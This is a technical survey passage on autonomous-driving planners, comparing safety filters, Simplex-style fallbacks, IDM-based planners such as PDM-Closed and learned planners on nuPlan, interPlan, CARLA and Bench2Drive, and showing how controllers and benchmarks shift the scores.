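In highway-env runs of 60 seconds, the system avoided failure in 100% of runs in light traffic, 98% in medium traffic and 84% in heavy traffic. Two older systems without slack avoided failure in 32% and 29% of runs in light traffic, and in 0% and 2% in heavy traffic. Shu and colleagues explain that the older systems' optimisation often had no solution or the car failed to slow down in time.

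Slack probably accounts for only part of this difference. When Shu and colleagues reduced it in their own system, success in three harder settings fell by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The older systems also used different planners. Despite the reference to safety guarantees in the paper's title, the method does not guarantee safety, because the program may violate the condition with a penalty. The failures in heavy traffic confirm this.

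### Switching to a trusted controller

A system can also hand over control completely instead of adjusting each command. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described this design, called the Simplex architecture, in 1998. An advanced controller drives until a monitor detects a safety risk, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. The advanced controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify, because the safety argument depends on the monitor and the simpler controller.

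The system must switch to the simpler controller while that controller can still recover. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay, it needs 43 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a monitor that waits until an obstacle is 40 metres away acts too late. The system also needs a stricter condition for handing control back, or it may switch back and forth.

Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) built a planner of this kind in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*. Normally, TransFuser++ drives. A monitor adds up the risks from other vehicles, lane markings, the road edge and right-of-way rules along the path TransFuser++ predicts. If the highest total along that path exceeds a threshold, an MPC planner takes over and looks for a lower-risk path.

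The tests in CARLA used 160 variations of a car or ambulance running a red light. TransFuser++ hit the other vehicle 48 times alone and 5 times when combined with MPC. But the combined system also hit trees or fences 7 times, which TransFuser++ alone never did. To avoid the other vehicle, MPC had planned turns too sharp for the PID controller to follow. TFv6, a newer version of the learned planner, had 8 vehicle collisions and no others without any filter.

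The monitor also covers only about 12.5 metres of road ahead, the length of path that TransFuser++ predicts. At the system's top speed of 15 m/s, the car needs 14 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s², so the monitor may detect a risk just beyond the predicted path too late for the car to stop. The tests also relied on exact vehicle speeds and lane positions from the simulator, and the system ran slower than real time.

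A fallback may also protect against the wrong danger. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a highway-env car faulty commands that made it skip checkpoints, enter closed areas or run out of its travel budget. The car completed its mission in about 44% of runs, and adding a Simplex monitor for collision risk did not improve this. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the figure to 73%. In fault-free runs, it rejected 1% to 11% of sound commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. In all 30 runs that still failed, the fallback had activated but had not been enough.

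### SafetyNet in San Francisco

In *SafetyNet*, an early road test of a filtered planner, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 300 hours of human driving and checked each trajectory before the car followed it. The first checks covered physical limits, such as acceleration and how quickly the path curves. Others covered predicted collisions and traffic rules, including red lights and right of way. If a trajectory failed, the program generated alternatives along the lane that maintained speed, kept distance or stopped, and chose the acceptable one closest to the network's plan.

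| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Network alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The fallback reduced both collisions and uncomfortable braking, so a filter need not make the ride rougher. But it also increased passive driving by 29.5%. The simulation may understate the risk of being hit from behind, because the other vehicles adjusted their speed to avoid collisions.

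The system then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control about 7.9% of the time. The test was far too short to confirm the collision rate, since 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles would mean an average of less than one collision in 150 miles.

Vitelli and colleagues also describe a simulated case that the fallback handled badly. The car was driving close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. Each trajectory had passed its check, but together they had put the car where the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. A check therefore needs to test whether a safe escape will still exist after the next few steps.

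### Rules for the final commands

A filter can also sit at the end of the chain and check the throttle, brake and steering commands. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached one to TFv6 without retraining it. Four rules limit acceleration based on obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth limits steering at high speed.

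The obstacle rule ignores anything outside a corridor around the path, so the car does not brake for vehicles parked at the kerb. Within the corridor, it calculates an RSS-style distance:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2a_{\text{ego}}} - \frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2a_{\text{obs}}} + v_{\text{ego}}\,\delta$$

where $a_{\text{ego}}$ and $a_{\text{obs}}$ are the braking rates and $\delta$ is the delay. This omits the acceleration that RSS allows during the response time. With the values from the first RSS example, it gives 45 metres instead of 56.5. The omission is reasonable here because the guard cuts the throttle when an obstacle is on the path, unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away.

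An optimisation then finds the permitted command closest to the original. Each rule limits acceleration or steering alone, so the optimisation only has to clip each of the two to its tightest limit. The correction takes little computation, and engineers can see which rule caused it.

The 200 Fail2Drive routes come in pairs, one with familiar objects and one with unfamiliar objects in the same place.

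| | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| success, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving Score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Driving Score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |

Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. The success figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, so small differences on the familiar routes may be due to chance. But the guard lowered success on Bench2Drive from 99.0% to 94.8%, which suggests that it brakes needlessly when the planner is already driving well.

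The guard cannot create a new path. With the guard, timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the share of routes penalized for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. In one case, the planner steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped the car there because no command satisfied the rules. The benchmark recorded a timeout, but on a real road the car would be stopped in the path of oncoming traffic.

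The guard also relies mostly on the planner's perception. If TFv6 does not detect a red light, neither the planner nor the guard will respond. Radar partly compensates, because it can detect a solid object that the network does not recognise. In one test, the guard stopped the car in front of a wall painted to look like open road.

### Recovering after a rejection

*AutoAgent0* tries to solve both problems, with a separate detector for perception and a recovery planner for deadlock. It scores each proposed trajectory for collisions, position on the road, time to collision and progress. If none passes, the vision-language model Opus 5 uses the camera images to pick a manoeuvre, such as creeping forwards, passing the obstacle or reversing. A program calculates the trajectory for that manoeuvre and scores it the same way. If the trajectory fails, the model receives the reason and tries again,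 up to three calls in all.

Adding the parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time shows what each contributes:

| Configuration | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| with trajectory checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| with improved perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| with recovery as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| all parts, with perfect perception | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checks alone prevented most collisions but left the car stuck more often. Better perception reduced both problems, because it found missed road users and removed objects that were not there. Recovery got the car moving again but led to almost three times as many collisions as braking alone, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than staying stopped.

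The threshold for accepting a trajectory involves the same trade-off. *AutoAgent0* reports a test of the full system on 34 routes:

| Score needed to pass | Collisions per route | Timeouts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

A threshold of 0.45 gave 0.147 collisions per route, or five in total compared with two at 0.43, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The rise in timeouts at the two strictest settings is clearer than the difference in collisions.

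The system is not ready for a real car. Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer. A car at 10 m/s travels 47 metres in that time, so it has to be stopped or braking while it waits. The separate detector does not provide fully independent evidence, because the researchers trained parts of it on objects in the same simulator. With SparseDriveV2, the program compared only the end of each trajectory with the map, so it could accept a path that crossed a kerb and returned to the road.

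### Planners that come to rely on the filter

If a filter is active during training, the planner may learn to depend on it. LA-RL's reward covers speed, lane changes, overtaking, collisions and time to collision, but does not penalize corrections by the safety layer. A reckless request that the layer turns into a safe movement can therefore earn as much as a sensible one. Shu and colleagues tested a simpler reward and less slack, but always kept the layer in place, so their results do not show how the planner would drive without it. Dependence would be most dangerous when the detector misses a vehicle, because the filter cannot correct for a vehicle that was not detected.

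The Fail2Drive guards avoid this by leaving a finished planner unchanged. Developers can still come to depend on a fallback, though. Vitelli and colleagues suggest that theirs makes it safe to deploy even networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving, because collisions stayed low regardless of how much training the network had. But even a network trained on the full 300 hours had a collision every 217 simulated miles with the fallback in place. A worse planner also triggers the fallback more often, so the fallback's flaws affect the driving more often.

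The remedy in training is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. The corrections can also become training examples, as *AutoAgent0* proposes. Before release, the team should test the planner in simulation with the filter switched off, and set a limit on how often the planner may need correcting. On the road, the car should record every intervention and the rule that triggered it. If interventions become more frequent after a software update or in a new town, engineers can investigate before a case arises that the filter cannot handle.

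## Comparing IDM-based planners with learned ones

The winning planner in the 2023 nuPlan challenge, a public motion-planning contest with 25 teams, used the IDM. Dauner and colleagues designed it to run the IDM formula fifteen times per step with different settings, simulate each result and carry out the best one. They also compared it with the plain IDM and several learned planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that researchers still use. Scores range from 0 to 100.

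| Planner | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77 | 76 | 38 | 27 ms |
| PDM-Closed (IDM with fifteen proposals) | 92 | 93 | 42 | 91 ms |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 | 7 ms |
| PDM-Hybrid (both combined) | 92 | 93 | 84 | 96 ms |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 | 43 ms |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 | 64 ms |
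| recorded human drive | 80 | 94 | 100 | – |

None of the learned planners drove as well as the plain IDM, a formula then 23 years old. The bottom row is a recording of human driving, which cannot respond when the cars around it leave their recorded paths, so its score drops to 80 in reactive traffic. This makes it an unfair measure of human driving, so PDM-Closed's score of 92 doesn't show that it drives better than a person.

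### How PDM-Closed picks a trajectory

The planner works through six steps:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the destination and takes their centrelines as its path.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction for the next 8 seconds.
3. It runs the IDM with target speeds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit, each along the centreline and along lines one metre to its left and right. This gives fifteen proposals, each 4 seconds long.
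4. It simulates each proposal with the same LQR controller and kinematic bicycle model that nuPlan uses, so it judges the movement the car would really make.
5. It scores the simulated movements for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.
6. It takes the proposal with the highest score, or brakes hard if even that one would cause a collision within 2 seconds.

The planner needs several target speeds because any single one made the car either too aggressive or too slow in some scenarios. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, it can choose between 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h at every step. It also gives poor scores to proposals that would collide with cars crossing from the side, which the IDM alone would ignore.

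Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *RAD-LAD*, write the score as

$$J = C_{\text{collision}}\; C_{\text{road}}\; C_{\text{progress}} \sum_i w_i C_i$$

PDM-Closed scores each trajectory by multiplying a sum by three penalties, for colliding, leaving the road and making almost no progress. Each penalty scales down the whole score, so a comfortable ride cannot compensate for a crash. The sum covers time to collision, driving direction, speed, progress and comfort. The score closely resembles nuPlan's own metric, so PDM-Closed picks its trajectories by roughly the measure later used to grade them.

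Dauner and colleagues removed the planner's parts one at a time. The reactive score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the different speeds, and to 86 without the predictions, so no single part accounts for the 15-point lead over the plain IDM.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emergency brake acts only when the car is travelling below 5 m/s, and that it then brakes at 4.05 m/s². At that rate, a car two seconds from a stationary obstacle can stop in time from any speed up to 16 m/s if its brakes respond at once, so the 5 m/s limit gives up protection that the brake could provide at higher speeds.

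### Why the open-loop score disagrees

The open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path over 8 seconds, and a large enough error reduces it to zero for that scenario. A plan to drive 2 m/s faster than the human did is off by 16 metres at the end, even in the same lane with nothing ahead. The IDM accelerates towards the speed limit whether or not the human did, so it makes many such errors.

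When Dauner and colleagues cut the IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², the planner's open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 77 to 54. At the lower limit, a car needs more than 100 seconds to reach 36 km/h from a standstill.

PDM-Open has the opposite problem. It is a small network that receives only the centreline and the car's own movements over the past two seconds. That is enough to predict where a human driver will be, and its open-loop score of 86 was the best in the comparison. But it cannot brake for other cars, because its input doesn't include them, and it also drifts off course, as in the example from the first section. In a version without the centreline, adding the past movements raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered the reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38.

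PDM-Hybrid is the clearest evidence that the open-loop score is a poor measure of how well a planner drives. It takes PDM-Closed's waypoints and applies a learned correction only to those more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues corrected all the waypoints, the open-loop score rose another 3 points, but the reactive score fell from 92 to 58.

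The challenge ranked entries by the average of their two closed-loop scores and their open-loop score. The plain IDM averaged 59 and Urban Driver 75, although the IDM did better in both closed-loop tests.

### What PDM-Closed cannot do

PDM-Closed came close to a perfect score on Val14 even though it never changes lanes. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) concluded that nuPlan mostly covers basic driving, so they built a harder test called interPlan. They took nuPlan scenes and added parked vehicles, traffic cones, crashed cars, pedestrians who step out, or a destination in another lane. The test has 80 scenarios, ten of each kind, and no planner was trained on them.

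| Situation | IDM | IDM with MOBIL | PDM-Closed | PDM-Closed directed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| construction zone | 0 | 21 | 18 | 27 |
| accident site | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| jaywalking pedestrians | 66 | 66 | 48 | 48 |
| edging past a parked vehicle | 0 | 0 | 74 | 93 |
| overtaking through the oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 9 | 28 |
| lane change, light traffic | 61 | 71 | 62 | 81 |
| lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 21 | 62 | 48 |
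| lane change, dense traffic | 61 | 70 | 62 | 80 |
| all 80 scenarios | 31 | 31 | 42 | 53 |

Even these totals overstate how well the two lane-followers perform. PDM-Closed gets more than half of its points from the three lane-change rows, and the plain IDM gets almost three-quarters. Neither planner reached the goal lane in any of those 30 scenarios, and both earned their points there by driving safely and smoothly in the wrong lane.

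The one-metre offsets explain most of the other rows. Two cars 1.9 metres wide can pass only if their centres are more than 1.9 metres apart, so a one-metre offset helps the planner pass a vehicle that sticks out into the lane but not one that blocks it. PDM-Closed got past the parked car in only one of the ten overtaking scenarios, the easiest, where there was no oncoming traffic. At accident sites it stopped behind the wrecks and waited.

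PDM-Closed also handled jaywalkers worse than the plain IDM. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute this to PDM-Closed looking only two seconds ahead when it judges speeds, so in two scenarios it reacted too late to avoid the pedestrian. In a third scenario, it swerved past the pedestrians at high speed, while the IDM stopped and let them cross.

Adding the MOBIL lane-change rule got the car into the goal lane in 52% of the lane-change runs, but only 80% of those runs were free of collisions. Some crashes happened because the controller swung from side to side while merging, others because the rule wrongly predicted that a fast car behind would brake.

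The best learned planners, DTPP and PDM-Open, scored only 25, and Urban Driver scored 4. The last column of the table shows a combined planner, in which the language model Llama-7B chose a manoeuvre once a second, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed carried it out. With a larger version of Llama, the combined planner scored 48. With GPT-3.5 it scored 40, less than PDM-Closed scored alone. Language models that wrote the waypoints themselves scored 16 to 22. Hallgarten and colleagues often saw the combined planner switch between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck.

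### Adding the missing manoeuvres by rule

Ghosh and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. Their planner RAD keeps PDM-Closed's method but gives it more to choose from:

- It searches for a route again at every step, whereas PDM-Closed fixes its path at the start.
- It runs the IDM along the neighbouring lanes too, including those for oncoming traffic.
- It adds a set of typical trajectories, which Ghosh and colleagues extracted from nuPlan's recordings of human driving.
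- It favours proposals that end closer to the destination.
- When something blocks the road, it reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving against the traffic.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan. Ghosh and colleagues also trained LAD, a small language model that produces a trajectory in 43 milliseconds, and it scored 40 on its own. Adding LAD's plan to RAD's proposals raised RAD's score to 74.

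PDM-Closed thus struggled on interPlan mostly because nobody had programmed the manoeuvres it needed, and much less because it lacked understanding. However, RAD is not purely rule-based, since some of its proposals come from human driving. It was also designed with PDM-Closed's known failures in mind, and a new kind of obstacle could require a manoeuvre that RAD lacks too.

### Learned planners catch up

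The 2023 ranking no longer holds. The table combines results from Le Large et al., Ghosh et al., Jaeger et al., and *G2DP* (Yu, Jin et al., 2026). Test14-hard is a smaller nuPlan set of difficult scenarios.

| Planner | Method | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | Test14-hard, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | IDM and scoring | 92.8 | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| RAD | IDM, more proposals | – | – | 80.5 |
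| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| G2DP without history | imitation with guidance | 91.1 | 86.7 | 77.6 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | reinforcement learning | – | 93.8 | – |
| Diffusion Planner, refined | imitation and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and a learned planner | 95.6 | 94.2 | – |

Diffusion Planner starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory over several passes. Its score drops by 7 points when the other cars react. Jaeger and colleagues explain that imitation planners are trained only on recorded traffic and adapt poorly to cars that follow the IDM. PDM-Closed scores about the same whether or not the other cars react, possibly in part because its own proposals also follow the IDM.

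G2DP also uses diffusion, but during the last passes it pushes the trajectory away from places where a second network expects other road users. Yu and colleagues found that removing all past movements from its input improved its driving in reactive traffic, raising its Test14-hard score from 73.9 to 77.6. PDM-Open had shown the same weakness three years earlier.

Planners trained with reinforcement learning can now score about as well as the IDM-based PDM-Closed, or better, without using rules at run time. CaRL, the small network that outputs pedal and steering commands, comes within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed in both modes and needs about a seventh of its computing time. GIGAFLOW was trained in simulation by driving among copies of itself, without nuPlan's recordings. It scores 93.8 on the nuPlan benchmark, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW's model is not public.

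Rules still help the imitation planners greatly. The refined version of Diffusion Planner generates variants of the learned plan and scores them by rules, which adds 10 points in reactive traffic. The same refinement adds about 6 points for G2DP without history.

The ranking also depends on which scenarios are used. Test14-hard consists of scenarios chosen because PDM-Closed did badly on them, so its low score there is partly a result of the selection. On Val14, planners have little room left to improve. Hallgarten and colleagues examined the 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of them the simulation was at fault, for example because the car started off the road, and in another eight the simulated traffic drove dangerously. Raising one scenario's score from zero to full marks adds 0.09 points to the Val14 average, so Mosaic's lead over GIGAFLOW is equivalent to about four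 such scenarios.

Both kinds of planner perform much worse in unfamiliar places. Yu and colleagues tested them on 411 scenarios from DeepScenario, a set of drone recordings of dense city traffic. PDM-Closed scored 80 for collision avoidance there, compared with 98 on Val14. G2DP scored 81 on the DeepScenario set and Diffusion Planner scored 70.

### Choosing between two planners at every step

Mosaic (April 2026) runs PDM-Closed alongside FlowDrive, a learned planner related to the diffusion models. The version of FlowDrive it uses already includes some rule-based selection. At every step, each planner proposes a trajectory, and a shared check rejects any that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. This check works at all speeds, unlike PDM-Closed's own. A scoring function then picks the better of the remaining trajectories. If none remain, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

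Mosaic scored 95.56 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 94.18 with reactive traffic, and it scored 54.10 on interPlan. In reactive traffic, it had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. Le Large and colleagues examined the system's components to find the source of the improvement.

| Configuration | Reactive score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
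| PDM-Closed as published | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive as published | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| both planners with the shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The check accounts for the whole fall in collisions, because each planner alone, with the check, has about as few collisions as the two together. Adding a second planner makes the car better at finishing its task. With two proposals to choose from, fewer scenarios score zero, and the score is 0.8 points higher than with the better single planner. Choosing between proposals without the check is dangerous, because a proposal's score falls only slightly if the cars would barely touch, so a plan that is good in other respects can be chosen even though it leads to a collision.

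Most of Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions resulted from the benchmark rather than the planner. No planner could have avoided ten of them, because the car started in or just before a collision or a false detection appeared in its path. Another two were the other driver's fault. The last four came from noisy detections and from predicting that other cars would hold their speed and direction.

On interPlan the combination helped more. Mosaic scored 10 points more than FlowDrive, the better of its two planners, and reached 29.8 at accident sites, where each planner alone scored zero. Its score in construction zones stayed at 17.9 because neither planner produced a good plan to choose. RAD scored 72 on the same benchmark, which suggests that having the right manoeuvre among the proposals matters more than having two different planners make them.

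### Classical planning with imperfect perception

All the scores so far in this section come from tests with perfect perception and an accurate map, so they don't show how an IDM-based planner performs when the cameras miss a car or place it a metre too far left.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, November 2026) tested this by replacing only the planner in UniAD, a 2023 end-to-end model that detects objects in camera images, predicts their movements and plans a path. Look tried sixteen textbook planners, each combining one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to choose the movement along it. None of them was PDM-Closed, so the study tests classical planning in general more than the IDM.

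The tests ran on 436 HUGSIM scenarios. HUGSIM's score multiplies the share of the route completed by a rating for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0, and nine of the sixteen replacements did better. The best, which scored 41.8, finds a path made of arcs that the car can drive, then uses optimisation to adjust steering and acceleration over the next three seconds. Look did not tune any of the planners on HUGSIM.

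| Car added to the scene | Best textbook planner | UniAD's planner | Gain and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.4 | 59.3 | +8.1 ± 3.0 |
| standing still | 45.4 | 26.6 | +18.8 ± 4.2 |
| driving the same way | 54.9 | 44.0 | +10.8 ± 3.4 |
| coming the other way | 30.3 | 12.5 | +17.8 ± 4.1 |
| crossing the path | 37.1 | 22.0 | +15.1 ± 8.0 |
| steering at the ego vehicle | 12.9 | 13.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

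The textbook planner drives around a standing car and checks its path against the predicted position of a moving one. This works as long as the prediction is right. UniAD's perception does not predict that a car will turn towards the ego vehicle, so the textbook planner brought no gain against such cars. The outcome depended on timing, and because UniAD's planner drives faster, the ego vehicle had sometimes already passed when the other car arrived.

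Because both planners used the same perception, the study also helps separate crashes caused by planning from those caused by perception. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them the textbook planner completed the route, so the fault was in UniAD's planner, not the perception. In 131 both planners hit a car, and the cause is unclear. Repeating those runs with exact object positions could have identified the cause, but Look did not do this.

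The textbook planner's advantage comes from more than caution. It starts more slowly than UniAD, but its gain was largest, at 14.6 points, in the scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed. HUGSIM does favour the textbook planner in one respect, because it does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane. UniAD is also an old model by now. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of all sixteen.

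No textbook planner was best on every benchmark. The one that did best on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on Val14 with replayed traffic, while a simpler one that samples smooth curves around the centreline scored 90.0. The simpler planner came within 3 points of PDM-Closed although its scoring doesn't copy nuPlan's metric, so copying the metric probably explains only a small part of PDM-Closed's success.

On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, the same planner scored 79.3 and beat PDM-Closed, whose score is 76.1 in Look's abstract but 75.2 in the paper's table. The abstract probably gives PDM-Hybrid's score by mistake, since Yu and colleagues list 75.19 for PDM-Closed and 76.07 for PDM-Hybrid.

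### PDM-Lite in CARLA

The best-known IDM-based planner in CARLA is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that uses the IDM formula to set its speed. It also simulates nearby road users a short time ahead to check for collisions. Jaeger and colleagues tested it on 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres with staged hazards. PDM-Lite completed every route, had a Driving Score of 73 compared with 64 for CaRL, and hit other vehicles half as often. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

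Besides having perfect perception, PDM-Lite reads from the simulator which hazard is about to occur and with what settings, then applies rules written for that hazard. No real car could do this, so Jaeger and colleagues see it more as a way to produce training examples for imitation than as a driver.

PDM-Lite works fairly well as a teacher. Jaeger and colleagues trained PlanT, a network that receives the exact positions of nearby objects, to copy PDM-Lite, and it scored 62. We should expect PlanT to do somewhat worse than PDM-Lite, because it has to react to hazards that PDM-Lite knew about in advance. CaRL did slightly better than PlanT without a teacher, so copying PDM-Lite is a convenient way to train a planner but not the only one.

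*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison, in which eight planners ran under one version of CARLA's rules. The table shows the Driving Scores of five of them on four sets of routes.

| Planner | Input | 42 Routes | Town05 Short | Town05 Long | Longest6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (imitation) | exact state | 89.6 | 84.1 | 56.1 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
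| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | exact state | 72.4 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| PDM-Lite (rules) | exact state | 86.4 | 86.9 | 50.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| TransFuser++ (imitation) | camera and lidar | 66.4 | 90.2 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 53.6 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | exact state | 29.4 | 51.3 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 27.6 |

Here two learned planners finish slightly ahead of PDM-Lite. CaRL beats it by 4 points on Longest6 but loses to it by 9 in Jaeger and colleagues' test on a closely related set of routes. The two groups used different versions of CARLA's scoring, so neither result establishes a clear winner. Diffusion Planner's fall from almost 90 on nuPlan to 27.6 is much too large for scoring differences to explain. Atasever and colleagues did not retrain the planner and had to convert CARLA's data into nuPlan's format, so unfamiliar roads and conversion errors may both have contributed.

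TransFuser++ is the only planner in the table that must detect other cars with its own sensors. Nearly all of the gap between its average and PDM-Lite's comes from Longest6, where it completed less than 5% of the distance. Without that set, its average would be 70.6 and PDM-Lite's 74.7. Atasever and colleagues attribute its lower average to errors that build up over long routes, but TransFuser++ beat PDM-Lite on Town05 Long, where the routes are similar in length to those in Longest6. Its near-total failure on one set of routes therefore looks more like a specific fault than a general effect of imperfect perception.

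All these planners did poorly with obstacles in the road, such as construction sites, accidents and opening car doors. When Atasever and colleagues scored each hazard separately, the average scores were 35.9 for PDM-Lite, 35.5 for CaRL, 33.7 for TransFuser++ and 32.8 for PlanT 2.0.

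## Checking that a test measures the planner

A closed-loop score depends on the planner and on three things the test supplies: the controller that carries out the plan, the traffic that responds to it and the formula that scores the drive. Any of these three can shift a score by more than the few points that separate most planners in a ranking.

### When the controller steers instead of the planner

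Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found in October 2026 that Bench2Drive's default PID controller often discards the planner's steering. The controller calculates one angle to a point about 4 metres along the planner's waypoints and another to the route's next target point, which the benchmark supplies. It uses the route angle if that angle is smaller or if the tracking error is large. This rule is meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaces the planner's steering in more than half of frames.

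Suppose a planner places its waypoint 1 metre to the left and 4 metres ahead to pass a parked van, which gives an angle of 14 degrees. If the route continues straight, the angle to the target point is zero, so the controller steers the car towards the van. The same rule helps when a planner's waypoints drift off the road, because the route angle brings the car back.

To measure the effect, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested two camera-based models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes, one from each scenario category. They also ran a baseline that ignores the sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point.

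| Driving Score on ten routes | Default test | Planner always steers | Target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| constant speed, no sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

Without the replacement, UniAD completed no routes successfully, down from three, while VAD still completed three. This difference did not show in the default test, where both models scored within 5 points of a car that cannot see.

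The last column shows the results after a second fault is also corrected. In the training data, the target point was usually 4 to 7 metres ahead of the car. During the test, UniAD received points at a median distance of 65 metres, and in 14% of frames the point was behind the car. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues instead supply the first point on the route that is at least 4.06 metres ahead, which helped both models.

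With both corrections, UniAD scores 37.6 on all 220 routes and VAD scores 46.2. The published scores are 45.8 and 42.4, so the corrections reverse their order. UniAD's score drops much less on the 220 routes than on the ten, which suggests that the small sample exaggerates the problem.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues recommend that the controller never replace the planner's steering, and that anyone citing an existing default score also report the score without replacement. The fault affects only models that use the default controller, two of the eight they examined. *Bench2Drive-Plan* gives every planner the official controller with identical settings, which removes differences in tuning, but a shared controller can still help one planner more than another.

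### How many points a controller is worth

Even a controller that follows the plan closely affects the score. In the tracker comparison by Wang and colleagues, planners of about equal quality scored between 79.6 and 86.7 depending on the tracker. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, left VAD's network unchanged and added a braking rule, a speed limit based on the distance to obstacles, and an optimiser that adjusts the network's trajectory to make progress and avoid other road users. VAD's score rose from 42.3 to 55.9, and its collisions fell from 117 to 97. A reader who saw only the new score might credit the network with an improvement that came entirely from the added code.

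nuPlan has the same problem with its LQR controller. Ghosh and colleagues replaced it with iterative LQR, which solves the tracking problem repeatedly, each time starting from its latest solution. Their language-model planner LAD rose from 78.4 to 82.5 on Val14 with reactive traffic, almost level with Diffusion Planner's 82.8 under the standard controller. Diffusion Planner might gain from the change too, so this does not show that the two are equally good. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even the recorded human trajectory lost about 3 points under the default LQR. PDM-Closed can avoid some of this loss because it simulates its proposals with that same controller before choosing one.

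Small adjustments to a controller can go unnoticed. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) uses another model's PID controllers but lowers the proportional steering gain to 1.8 because its own car was oversteering. The change is sensible, but the two models' published scores now reflect different controllers as well as different planners.

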